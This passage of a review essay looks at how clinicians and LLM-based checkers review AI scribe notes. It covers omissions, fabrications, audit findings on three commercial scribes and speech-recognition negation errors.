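The best reply is to design checks that are hard to complete without the source. For example, the system could ask the doctor to enter the dose from the package or pharmacy record before showing her the dose in the draft, then flag any difference. Unlike a tick box, this would keep the two readings independent. It would be tedious, so it would be better suited to a few drugs where a mistake could do serious harm than to all nine items of DON'T PANIC.

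Zhao and colleagues draw similar conclusions for nursing. They want policies to define an independent check, reserve it for higher-risk situations and give staff the time and equipment to do it. In some studies, reminders, feedback and audits using barcodes improved adherence, although the evaluations were few and inconsistent. Most of these measures are beyond an individual doctor's control. She can choose to compare the amlodipine dose with the pharmacy record, but her employer decides whether she can open that record from the same screen and whether she has time to read it during clinic.

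## The view that checking cannot rest mainly on the signing clinician

Since employers control so much of how review happens, supporters of a third view think the hospital and the company that sold it the scribe should take over much of the checking. Joshua Ohde, Lauren Rost and Joshua Overgaard of the Mayo Clinic make part of the case in *The Burden of Reviewing LLM-Generated Content*, a perspective in NEJM AI. According to a summary by OncoDaily, they dispute the idea that a human reviewer is a sufficient safeguard, citing the mental effort of reviewing and the way accountability shifts onto clinicians, and they call for shared responsibility.

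*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) calls one form of this burden an "accountability paradox". In a pilot of AI-drafted reports, professional responsibility required clinicians to verify everything, even though the AI was highly accurate. The paper proposes selective verification, with clinicians retaining formal authorship.

In the editorial *AI Scribes: Are We Measuring What Matters?*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) object that most studies so far report time saved, clinicians' satisfaction and the quality of the draft, which don't show whether patients are harmed more or less often than with notes made another way. They partly blame the exemption of many scribes from device law, which leaves their makers with little commercial reason to publish safety data.

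Coiera and Fraile-Navarro also raise a problem with relying on the doctor's memory. Writing a note helps a doctor decide what matters and test her reasoning, so if software writes it, she may know the case less well when she reviews the draft. Medical Economics (2026), reporting on a UK review, mentions anecdotal accounts of clinicians who didn't recognise their own notes or remember a patient at the next visit. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro offer only tentative evidence of harm, from a project in which experts judged that about one in six AI-drafted pre-anaesthesia assessments had a negative effect on clinical decisions. They leave the question open, and accept that scribes may prevent some errors by relieving exhausted clinicians.

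The best argument for this view concerns omissions. Sorin and Klang agree that clinicians must review drafts, but argue that review can't catch every flaw because a note doesn't show what it lacks. They also worry about notes that leave out the reason for a plan. Suppose the doctor in the invented blood pressure visit decides against a higher dose of amlodipine because the drug can cause swollen ankles. She doesn't say so aloud, and the signed note contains only "continue amlodipine 5 mg". Three months later a colleague sees a high reading, finds no reason for the low dose and increases it. An AI-generated summary of the chart could add to the problem by describing the patient as free of side effects.

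The doctor who signed a note may never look at it again, even when its information is reused. Sorin and Klang suggest asking, at each reuse, whether the information was complete and correct, whether anyone corrected it, and whether it affected care. A hospital can answer those questions across departments far more easily than one doctor can.

### Links from the draft to the transcript

The simplest way to help is to make direct verification faster. An AI scribe can link each sentence it writes to the transcript passage that supports it. The doctor can then click on "amlodipine 10 mg" to read the patient's words or hear those few seconds of audio. If the software has invented an examination, it should have no supporting passage to link to, though it may link to an irrelevant one.

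The link in the amlodipine example can also mislead. It leads to a passage in which the woman gives her dose as 10 mg, but she corrects herself some minutes later. A doctor who reads only the linked passage will believe the wrong dose has been verified.

Links also can't help with a fact that was left out of the note, because there is no sentence to click on. A product could highlight the parts of the transcript that no sentence draws on, but most of a conversation doesn't belong in the note, so the doctor would have to search through pages of mostly irrelevant highlighted text.

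### A second model that checks the draft

Another option is to give the transcript and the draft to a second language model, called an LLM judge, to flag problems before the doctor reads anything. This can work well for checking the statements a note contains. Fox and colleagues cite a benchmark on which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated hospital summaries.

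Researchers have paid less attention to omissions than to hallucinations. In *Don't ignore omissions*, Reiter (2026) counted roughly five times as many papers on hallucination as on omission in a large collection of computational linguistics research from early 2024. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of whether AI checkers catch facts missing from scribe notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their audit of three scribes.

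The researchers needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. They couldn't use clinicians' notes as the standard for comparison, because their model-based audit of 98 such notes found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every one. Instead, a model extracted a list of facts from each transcript without seeing any note, and other models checked the list. The researchers used this list to repair the clinician's note, then made copies that each contained a single error. They removed a fact in 298 copies and added or altered one in 202. All the consultations were simulated, acted or written for research.

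In the clinical notes, 32% of the listed facts appeared in more than one place, which made them harder to remove. When the team tried to delete every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed a later check, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

They then tested eight judge designs on 495 of the pairs. The designs differed in whether the judge checked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the researchers asked once or combined eight answers.

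Each design's score is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note worse than the clean version, counting a tie as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

Those figures overstate how well the judges would do in a clinic, where there is no clean version to compare with. On single notes, the best of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Two designs that gave a yes-or-no answer on completeness flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the clean notes. Asking about missing information made them flag more notes of both kinds without making them much better at telling the two apart.

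The size of the problem depends on the model. When the researchers repeated two designs with a judge from the Gemini family, it still found added or altered content much more easily than omissions. But one of the designs flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and only 2.1% of clean notes, so a plain judge isn't always useless. The main experiment also ran its judges without step-by-step reasoning, to reflect the cost limits of a working product. Allowing more reasoning improved results for some prompts, but the gap between detecting added content and detecting missing content widened.

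### Why a missing fact is harder to check

A checker can use the wording of a false statement to search for evidence against it. If a draft contains "no chest pain", the checker can search the transcript for talk of chest pain and compare the answer with the note.

An omission leaves nothing in the note to check. To find that the patient's correction to her dose is missing, the checker has to identify the correction in the transcript, determine that it belongs in the note, and then search the note for it. It has to do this for every fact in the consultation, and a checker asked only "is anything missing?" has to work out these steps for itself. It must also distinguish harmful gaps from ordinary brevity, since every good note leaves things out.

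Fox and colleagues also cite AbsenceBench, an experiment outside medicine in which language models were much worse at identifying deletions than insertions, even though they could see both the original document and the edited copy. The experiment suggests a cause in how these models process text. They relate each piece of text to other pieces, and a gap gives them no piece to relate to. Marking where text had been removed recovered much of the lost performance, but a checker of clinical notes can't add such markers without already knowing where the gaps are.

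### Listing the facts before checking them

It can, however, turn one vague question into many specific ones. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) breaks a conversation between a patient and a clinician into separate facts and identifies those missing from the written history. It weights each missing fact by its importance to a simulated differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms, and reports broad agreement with clinical experts. The weighting is a good way to separate important omissions from trivial ones, but a fact can also matter for reasons other than diagnosis. A penicillin allergy may barely change the list of possible conditions and still matter a great deal to whoever prescribes the antibiotic. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues) proposes EmbedKDECheck, a detector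 that needs less computing power, along with a dataset for testing such tools.

Fox and colleagues tested two methods that list the transcript's facts before checking the note for them. The first is a pipeline in which one model extracts facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to lose each of the rest, and a third checks whether each fact appears in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing. The second method is a single long prompt, which optimisation software rewrote until it included instructions to list the transcript's facts and look for each one. The researchers ran this prompt three times per note and took the majority verdict.

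The table compares the two methods with the best plain judge, first on the constructed notes and then on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes.

| Method | Constructed notes: with omission flagged / clean flagged | Commercial notes: with omission flagged / cleared notes flagged | What a flag contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight plain judges | 8.3% / 6.5% | 29.9% / 9.8% | A score |
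| Fact-listing pipeline | 24.6% / 2.7% | 51.7% / 22.4% | The missing fact, its severity and a transcript quote |
| Optimised prompt | 36.9% / 6.2% | 85.1% / 44.2% | A score below 10 |

A hospital could use the constructed-note figures to estimate its workload roughly. The earlier audit found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes, so about 150 of 1,000 drafts might have one. The pipeline would flag about 37 of those and miss about 113, and it would also flag about 23 sound notes. The optimised prompt would flag about 55 and miss about 95, and it would also flag about 53 sound notes.

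The commercial notes make even that estimate doubtful. Both methods flagged far more of them, because real drafts omit facts in many places, while each constructed draft omitted only one. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real omissions that the audit's strict standard did not count. After the researchers reset the optimised prompt's threshold for these notes, the prompt caught 32.2% of those with a verified omission and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the others. A hospital would also need to set its own threshold, using notes that its staff had already checked.

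The pipeline costs about $0.45 a note, compared with about $0.05 for the optimised prompt, but its flags are more useful to a busy doctor because they name the fact to check. She can act on "Check whether the note records the clindamycin allergy" in seconds, whereas with only a score of 9 she would have to reread everything. Among the commercial notes with a verified omission that the pipeline flagged, about three-quarters had a flag naming the same fact as the audit, judging by overlap in wording.

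Fox and colleagues designed the pipeline and work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. They publish the prompts and the judgements on the constructed notes, and they include a checker from Composo's own commercial service among the poor performers, though it had been instructed that omissions were not errors. However, no clinician outside the team has labelled the omissions in their benchmark. A physician on the team regraded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's flags. The physician rated all ten as clinically material, but only one as critical at first and six after reconsidering.

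### Fields that show what nobody established

An AI scribe can also avoid some of the problem by marking certain gaps in the draft. For example, it could always include a line for allergies and write "not established" unless the conversation made clear whether the patient has any. A doctor can easily overlook a blank or missing line, and "no known allergies" would be a guess. "Not established" prompts the doctor to ask the patient or open the chart.

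This helps the doctor notice omissions, roughly as AbsenceBench's markers helped language models. It is possible because the designer can decide in advance that every note should cover allergies. The chronic disease system described earlier has a related rule that escalates a case as urgent if a critical task for the patient's disease is missing. Nobody can create a field for everything a patient might mention, so these fields would probably work best for allergies, current doses and other facts that almost every note needs.

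They also depend on how accurately the scribe assesses its own transcript. If the recogniser drops the patient's "uh-uh", the chest pain field will read "not established" although she answered the question. That is safer than an invented denial, but if half the fields in every draft read "not established", doctors will soon learn to ignore those entries.

### Trained reviewers and sampled audits

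Some companies offer human review of AI drafts. Ciesla (2026), in *Human in the loop*, recommends pairing fast AI drafts with human review to reduce errors, liability and physicians' workload. ScribeEMR's *AI Medical Scribing* describes staff who prepare AI-generated notes before the clinician signs them. It lists the work that remains after drafting, including verifying medications, adding missing details and updating problem lists. Both sources promote the arrangement, so a buyer should ask for error rates before and after human review.

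A trained reviewer can replay an unclear answer, and after a few hundred notes from one product she will know where the product tends to fail. She can ask the doctor whether he examined the ankles, a question that a link or a fact list drawn from the transcript would never prompt. But she wasn't in the room, her review means another person hears a private conversation, and the doctor's memory of the visit fades while the draft waits in a queue.

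A sampled audit checks how well the whole process works without correcting every note. Staff draw signed notes at random, compare them with the recordings and count the errors by type. The hospital has to keep those recordings at least until the audit is finished. The sample also has to be large enough, because if one note in 20 contains a serious error, an audit of 20 notes has about a 36% chance of finding none.

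Audits can reveal changes that an individual doctor would struggle to notice. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro suggest re-evaluating scribes as suppliers update the models inside them, and making incident reporting mandatory. But a hospital may not know when an update has happened. Fox and colleagues could not find a version number for any of the three products they audited.

The error count also depends heavily on the reviewer and the standard used. In the same audit, the reviewing models found a failure in 28% to 97% of a sample of notes, depending on how strict a standard they applied. Human raters can also disagree badly. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 220 emergency department notes were each rated twice on a common quality scale, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the ratings. They also describe a scribe vendor's evaluation in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%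 of the vendor's AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. To tell whether its scribe is getting worse, a hospital needs to define each error in writing and keep using the same definitions.

### What the clinician might stop catching

Defenders of clinician review reply that these methods are weakest where the doctor is most needed. Links and fact lists rely on the transcript, so they can't catch speech recognition errors or supply anything that nobody said aloud. The pipeline is also poor at spotting invented content, so it needs a separate checker. Neither method reliably detected when a fact was missing from its proper section but appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of 57 such cases, although a doctor who read the whole note could still have found the information.

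The checkers did better on serious omissions. On the constructed notes, the pipeline caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical, and the optimised prompt caught 58.9%. At those rates, the checkers are a useful addition to the doctor's review but miss too many critical omissions to replace it.

KevinMD's *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice* (2026) warns physicians about the reassuring sound of "a physician in the loop", and "checked by AI" could reassure them in the same way. A doctor who sees no flags may read the draft less carefully, which is a form of automation bias. Suppose she would catch 30 of 100 omissions on her own, and the checker flags 25. If she acts on every flag, she catches more than she would alone as long as she finds more than five of the other 75 herself. At these rates, her own reading would have to get much worse before using the checker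 led her to miss more omissions overall.

The trade-off is less favourable for other errors. If the clinician reads less carefully and misses an invented examination, a checker that looks only for omissions will not catch it. Frequent false alarms would also lead her to dismiss the flags. The software could reduce both risks by showing exactly which comparisons it made, such as "allergies compared with transcript; examination findings not checked", and never marking a whole note as verified.

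## Which facts in AI drafts are most often wrong

A short list of facts to check works only if serious errors are concentrated in a few parts of the note. If they are spread throughout, a doctor who verifies only the doses and allergies will find a small share of them and might do better to read the whole draft more slowly. The best evidence on this is the audit by Fox and colleagues, which searched notes from three commercial scribes for many kinds of error and recorded where they occurred.

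### How the audit found its errors

The audit used 142 consultations: 57 recorded UK primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 simulated US outpatient visits, and 40 scenarios that the team wrote. Thirty of the scenarios deliberately included details that scribes tend to mishandle. The three products, labelled Scribes A, B and C, produced 565 notes. Scribes B and C worked from the audio. Scribe A worked from a written transcript and produced two notes per consultation in different formats, so it supplied half of the total.

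Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, then compared each note with its transcript twelve times. In eleven of the comparisons, it looked for a different known type of error each time, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It found 13,678 candidate errors and discarded 7,780 of them as unimportant. Nobody checked the discarded candidates.

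The other 5,898 candidates went to two reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each received the full note and transcript and was told to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to. A third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 findings, about one in ten. Different searches often found the same mistake, so the team estimates that the 618 findings represent about 265 separate errors.

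At least one upheld finding appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). Some of these errors arose because the team ran the test without patient records. When the team excluded invented identities and calendar dates, 140 notes (24.8%) still had at least one upheld finding.

A clinic shouldn't treat either figure as a forecast. The share of affected notes was 43.4% for the UK recordings and 13.5% for the ten scenarios written without traps, so a different mix of consultations would have given a different average. The share also differed by product, at 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because A worked from a transcript and so couldn't make speech-recognition errors. Leaving out invented identities and dates also reverses the order of B and C.

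### Where the errors gathered

Software sorted the findings into 17 groups by how similar their descriptions were. The table shows the six largest. The importance ratings come from the reviewing models.

| Kind of failure | Findings | Separate errors (estimate) | Consultations | Findings rated highly important | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medications missing or wrong | 111 | 47 | 33 | 71 | A, B, C |
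| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | 49 | A, B, C |
| Spoken diagnosis missing | 53 | 32 | 22 | 52 | A |
| "Yesterday" and similar words turned into calendar dates | 44 | 20 | 17 | 2 | B, C |
| Examination recorded in a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 | 33 | B, C |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | No estimate | 11 | 21 | A, B, C |

The most frequent errors weren't always the most important. Invented dates were the fourth-largest group, but the models rated only two of them highly important. In a smaller group of 14 findings, the drafts recorded options under discussion as prescriptions or orders already issued, and the models gave 13 of these the top rating.

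The serious findings appear concentrated in a few areas. Across the whole audit, the models rated 317 findings highly important. Of these, 205 (65%) involved allergies and medications, invented identities, missing diagnoses or remote examinations. Adding the two groups in which drafts recorded plans as completed actions brings the total to 239 (75%). Fox and colleagues tell clinicians to read these five areas closely.

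That favors a short checklist, but it probably overstates how concentrated the errors are. When repeats are removed, the four largest sources of important findings contain only about half of the estimated 265 separate errors. The groups also depend partly on the sorting software. Of the 24 settings the team tried, only the one it chose kept all 111 allergy and medication findings together. A doctor checking the drug list would look in the same place however the software grouped the findings, but "allergies and medications" is a broad heading, and checking everything under it could take a while.

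Some of the smaller groups of errors come from one difficult conversation, so they are weak evidence about scribes in general. All 18 errors about which relative had which illness came from a single consultation, as did all 11 in which a note recorded a splint that the clinician had proposed and immediately withdrawn.

There is better reason to think that the main types of error aren't peculiar to one company. Fox and colleagues regrouped the findings into eleven broad families and found 45 cases, across nine of the families, in which different products made the same type of error in the same consultation. They also cite an NHS trust's evaluation of four products in hospital services, in which accuracy varied more with the clinical setting than with the product. A department could therefore start with a common list and adapt it, which matters if it changes supplier.

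### Examinations during telephone calls

A clinician can read a draft sensibly and still miss an error, as the notes that recorded physical examinations during telephone calls show. In the rash consultation described earlier, the patient did describe a rash, but the note wrongly recorded that the clinician had seen it.

A doctor who later reads "Patient reports a red rash on the arm" will understand that nobody has looked at it yet. If she reads "Red rash on the arm" under the examination heading, she will assume a colleague has looked at it and may decide not to look again. On a separate scale of clinical severity, the models graded all 42 findings in this group as critical, meaning that they could plausibly change what a clinician does or make care less safe.

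How often this happens cannot be calculated from the audit, because the collection has no reliable labels showing which of the other consultations were remote. The ten affected consultations are those whose transcripts make clear that no examination took place. Ten out of 12 remote consultations would be alarming, but the problem would be much less common if there were 60.

This is also one of the quickest errors to catch. The clinician knows whether the visit was by telephone, so she only needs to glance at the examination heading. An AI scribe connected to the appointment system could prevent the error by leaving that section blank for telephone visits.

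### What the audit leaves uncertain

Every consultation was simulated, acted or invented. Real patients interrupt, wander off the subject and bring relatives, so live consultations might produce more errors, or different ones. All the consultations were in English and came from primary care or outpatient clinics, so the results are a poor guide to hospital wards or psychiatric assessments.

The audit also didn't review clinicians' own notes from the same consultations in the same way, so it can't show whether clinicians would have made fewer errors or made them in the same places. Fox and colleagues cite one supplier's comparison in which reviewers found fabrications in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The physicians did better, but 20% is high enough to raise the question of what the reviewers counted as fabrication.

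Models did nearly all the judging, and Claude Opus 5 reviewed candidates that it had proposed. That doesn't seem to have made it lenient, since it rejected 90.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.5. But both models read the same transcripts, and an error that all twelve searches missed could not be counted.

Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing which candidates the panel had upheld. Fox, the lead author and a physician, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings. A clinician with no other involvement in the study agreed with all 12 in a different sample. These checks are useful support, but they cover only 33 of the 618 findings, and the team has the commercial interest in AI evaluation mentioned earlier.

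The same samples contained 13 candidates that the panel had rated highly important but rejected. The clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. In one case, a patient had a rash that faded under pressure, but the note recorded a rash that didn't fade. The clinician had mentioned that kind of rash when explaining the warning signs of meningitis, and the note presented it as something observed.

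This result may mean that the panel was so strict that it rejected many real errors, or that clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error and asked whether it is one. The clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, and the samples contained no obviously false candidates to test the second explanation.

### How the instruction changes the count

In the experiment described earlier, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge the same 1,295 candidates, drawn from 115 notes, under a strict and a lenient instruction. It upheld 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The strict instruction was to reject complaints about reasonable inference or clinically unimportant differences, and to reject when uncertain. The lenient instruction was to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before the note entered the record, even if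 it was minor or arguable.

The model changed its verdict on 902 candidates, always from rejected to upheld. This explains the earlier range of 28% to 97% of notes with an error.

The choice of model also made a large difference, though a smaller one than the instruction. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone found an error in 54.8% of the same notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5. Combining the two models and adding a third to settle disagreements raised the share of upheld candidates by only one percentage point over Claude Opus 5 alone.

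A supplier who says that 30% of its notes contain an error and one who says 95% could be describing the same notes if they count errors differently. Fox and colleagues mention a supplier that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information but counted a gap only if the missing information was major or critical. A buyer needs to see the instructions given to the reviewers, and preferably some of the errors they decided not to count.

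In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect from inside a company that makes documentation software. They used a language model to judge AI notes from 100 anonymised consultations. When the judge treated anything not explicitly stated in the transcript as a fabrication, the average fabrication rate was 35.2%. When they allowed reasonable clinical inference and gave the judge medical reference material, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

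Vachhani and colleagues conclude that the stricter rule was wrong, and they must be right about some sentences. For example, "metformin" should not count as a fabrication because the patient used its brand name. But their lenient rule also accepts a note that lists a likely peptic ulcer when the patient described only burning stomach pain and antacid use, even if the doctor never named the condition. A doctor reviewing that draft would want to know that the software had added a diagnosis. Such an addition would also make a scribe a medical device under the Australian rules described earlier.

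The choice of standard also affects the case for a short list, because the strict review favoured errors that the models could check against the text. The effect is clearest for candidate errors about text under the wrong heading. The panel upheld 4.3% of these in this sample, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

Fox and colleagues grouped only the 618 findings that survived the strict review. Nobody knows whether the hundreds of extra errors upheld under the lenient instruction would fall into the same groups. Many were presumably minor and don't need to be covered by a list of high-risk facts, but the meningitis example suggests that some were not minor.

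### Human reviewers found mostly omissions

Different errors dominate in studies with human reviewers. In Biro's test of two commercial scribes, described earlier, medical residents found 127 errors in 31 of 44 drafts. Omissions made up 55 of the 66 errors from one product (83%) and 33 of the 61 from the other (54%). Irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6% of the first product's errors and 25% of the second's.

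The residents had just read the scripts aloud, so they were better placed to notice what was missing than a doctor opening her drafts in the evening. The exact percentages could easily change with different conversations, because there were only 11 scripts, a senior physician had edited them for clarity, and the same two researchers played all the patients.

Omissions made up only 23.1% of the upheld findings in Fox and colleagues' audit, although the search for them produced 1,284 candidates for the panel to review, more than any other search for a single type of error. The panel upheld 6.1% of these candidates, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. If it had upheld omissions at the same rate as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class of error in the audit.

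To find out why the panel had rejected so many omissions, the team had a model re-read 40 of them. It classed 17 as unimportant and nine as facts that this kind of note didn't need. The panel had rejected another ten because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Not counting these as omissions is defensible, but it can understate the software's errors. If a penicillin allergy appears only in a sentence about a childhood illness, a pharmacist who looks under "Allergies" may still miss it.

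The two kinds of study agree much more closely when both count the share of notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, and they compare this with a pilot in which physicians reviewed their own AI drafts and reported an accidental omission in 18%. The reviewers and methods were so different that the similarity may be partly luck, but it suggests that the low 23.1% share reflects how the panel judged omissions more than unusually complete notes.

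### How AI notes compared with human ones

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a US Veterans Health Administration study led by Ashok Reddy. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

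The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in every case. Federal Practitioner, a journal for clinicians in US government health services, reports that the gap was widest for a patient with acute low back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes 20.3. The AI notes also scored lower on all ten aspects of quality, especially thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Background noise and face masks widened the gap.

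A low score for thoroughness fits with the evidence on omissions, but the study scored quality and didn't count errors. A note could lose points because it left out the patient's leg weakness or because it was badly organised. The scores may also be unreliable, because the raters used a modified version of the instrument from the emergency department study mentioned earlier, where two ratings of the same note barely correlated. Unreliable scoring alone is unlikely to have produced a gap of more than 23 points, but smaller differences deserve less confidence.

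The apparent quality of AI notes can also vary greatly with the test used. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six products used in Canadian primary care, rated all of their notes good to excellent but still found persistent omissions. Doctors therefore can't assume that notes rated "excellent" are complete.

Neither comparison covers the notes that reach the patient's record. Taylor Anderson, whose own study of five scribes found an average of three errors per case with the potential for moderate to severe harm, pointed out to Federal Practitioner that the veterans' study didn't include drafts that a clinician had edited. Hospitals would most like to see notes written by doctors compared with AI drafts corrected by doctors, because that is usually the choice in practice.

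### Why the percentages can't be compared

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report the lowest error rates in this literature in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They tried 18 ways of instructing a language model to write notes, each on 25 transcripts of simulated primary care consultations. Fifty doctors took part in the review, with two assigned to each note. The pair checked every sentence of the note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

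The doctors found that 1.47% of note sentences had no support in the transcript, and that 3.45% of transcript sentences were wrongly left out of the notes. These rates are per sentence, and a note has many sentences, so they can't be compared directly with Fox and colleagues' 31.3%.

The 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences, or about 29 each. Of these, 191 (1.47%) were unsupported, roughly two for every five notes. The transcripts were much longer, at about 110 sentences each, and the notes omitted 1,712 of those sentences (3.45%), or nearly four per note. Omissions were therefore about nine times as common as unsupported statements, although the omission percentage is only a little over twice as high because it is a share of the longer transcripts. Among the errors that could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, omissions still outnumbered unsupported statements by 286 to 84.

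These counts don't show how many notes had an error, because errors cluster in some notes. One of the 18 versions broke the transcript into short facts before writing the note, and its 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 unsupported sentences. Asgari and colleagues dropped that version, so an average that includes it doesn't describe any product a clinic could buy. Their better instructions did much more to reduce errors. Between two other versions, serious omissions fell from 24 to ten and serious unsupported statements from four to one. Asgari and colleagues also claim that the improved notes contained fewer major errors than human-written ones, but Fox and colleagues describe the work as affiliated with a supplier.

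An error type's share of all errors can also mislead, because it rises when other errors become less common. If a scribe makes ten omissions and ten fabrications in a week, and an update removes eight of the fabrications, omissions rise from 50% to 83% of its errors even though their number hasn't changed. In Biro's test, the products also differed in their number of omissions, with 55 in one product's 22 drafts and 33 in the other's 22.

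| Study | Who judged | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Language models with strict instructions | Notes with at least one upheld error | 31.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | The same models | Omissions as a share of upheld findings | 23.1% |
| Biro | Residents who had read the scripts aloud | Drafts with at least one error | 70% |
| Biro | The residents, with two researchers sorting the errors | Omissions as a share of errors, for each product | 83% and 54% |
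| Asgari and colleagues | Pairs of doctors | Note sentences without support in the transcript | 1.47% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Pairs of doctors | Transcript sentences wrongly left out | 3.45% |

Only the 31.3% and the 70% share a unit, and even for those two, the reviewers applied different standards to different conversations. A buyer who ranked the six results would learn very little about which software was safest.

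### What a short list would catch

The evidence supports using a short list to catch many of the serious errors visible in a draft. Allergies and medications belong on it, as do examinations and plans written as completed actions. A clinic could probably drop the other two items if its scribe takes the patient's name and sex from the chart and reliably includes the spoken diagnosis. Of the audit's 216 highly important findings outside those two groups, the three remaining items cover 138 (64%).

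The list still misses about a third of errors, including false denials of symptoms and distorted test results. Its true coverage could be much lower, because this estimate relies on the strict panel's judgement of what counts as an error, which favours the kinds of mistake that a list covers best.

Omissions are harder to catch with a list. Like the fixed fields described earlier, a list can prompt the doctor to look for allergies or a diagnosis, but not for everything a patient might mention. In Asgari and colleagues' study, 55% of the serious omissions concerned the patient's current problems, the part of the note that varies most between visits.

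Suppose the woman in the invented blood pressure visit had also said that she now gets breathless on the stairs, and the draft left it out. Her doctor could confirm the amlodipine dose with the pharmacy, check the allergies, examination and plan, and find nothing wrong. The doctor would notice the omission only by remembering the symptom or checking the recording or transcript.

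## Why negations go wrong between speech and note

Suppose the draft had recorded the woman's breathlessness as denied instead of leaving it out. That would be a polarity error, and none of the five checks that Fox and colleagues recommend would prompt her doctor to look for it. Often a single short word separates a symptom the patient has from one she doesn't. The speech recogniser can leave that word out of the transcript, or the language model can misapply it when writing the note. The dialogue below is invented, except where it comes from a named study.

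### Small words and sounds that the recogniser loses

A patient says "I can't lie flat", and the speech recogniser writes "I can lie flat". This is an easy mistake because English speakers often barely pronounce the "t" in "can't". The language model then puts the sentence into clinical terms and writes "Denies orthopnoea" in the note. Orthopnoea is breathlessness when lying down, a typical symptom of heart failure, so the note now records a warning sign as absent when the patient reported it.

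Speech recognition has made errors on short words for years. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) compared a recogniser with human transcribers and found that both made most of their insertions and deletions on short function words, which are mainly grammatical. Most of those errors were probably harmless, but "no" and "not" are just as short and may be dropped or inserted in the same way. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical uses, also lists short, frequent words among the common sources of error.

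Patients often answer without using a word. When the doctor in the invented blood pressure visit asks about chest pain, the woman says "uh-uh", meaning no. "Uh-huh" means yes, and the two differ mainly in whether a catch in the throat or a breath separates the syllables. If the recogniser writes "uh-huh", the note will read "Reports chest pain". If it writes nothing, the language model has a question with no answer, and it may omit chest pain or fill in "Denies chest pain". That would be correct for this woman, but it would be wrong if a patient had said "mm-hm", meaning yes.

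The best figures on these sounds come from a test described in *The impact of using AI-powered voice-to-text technology for clinical documentation*, a systematic review. Two graduate students re-enacted 36 primary care consultations, and researchers ran the recordings through speech recognisers from Google and Amazon.

| What the researchers scored | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 11.8% wrong | 12.8% wrong |
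| All sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" | 40.8% wrong | 57.2% wrong |
| Only the sounds that carried clinical information | 94.7% wrong | 98.7% wrong |

The test dates from 2021 and used only two students' voices, so current products may do much better. But a supplier's overall accuracy figure would not be evidence of this, because both recognisers got nearly nine in ten words right while missing almost every clinically important sound.

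A recogniser can also transcribe a hesitation as an answer. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), the machine's most common substitution was to write an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" where the speaker had hesitated with "uh" or "um". Human transcribers did this much less often, possibly because they used the context of the conversation. If a patient says "um" while thinking about whether she has had chest pain, the transcript could therefore show "uh-huh", which reads as a yes.

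Like any recogniser error, these errors won't show up when the doctor compares the note with the transcript, but the doctor can prevent some of them by saying "no chest pain, then" during the visit. Clinicians interviewed for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* already name the place aloud for the microphone when a patient points to where it hurts. The same habit would work for a nod or a shake of the head.

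### When the transcript is right and the note is wrong

A doctor asks, "Has the chest pain gone?" The patient says "No", meaning that she is still in pain, but the note reads "No chest pain". The speech recogniser transcribed her answer correctly, but the language model applied her "no" to the pain instead of to the question.

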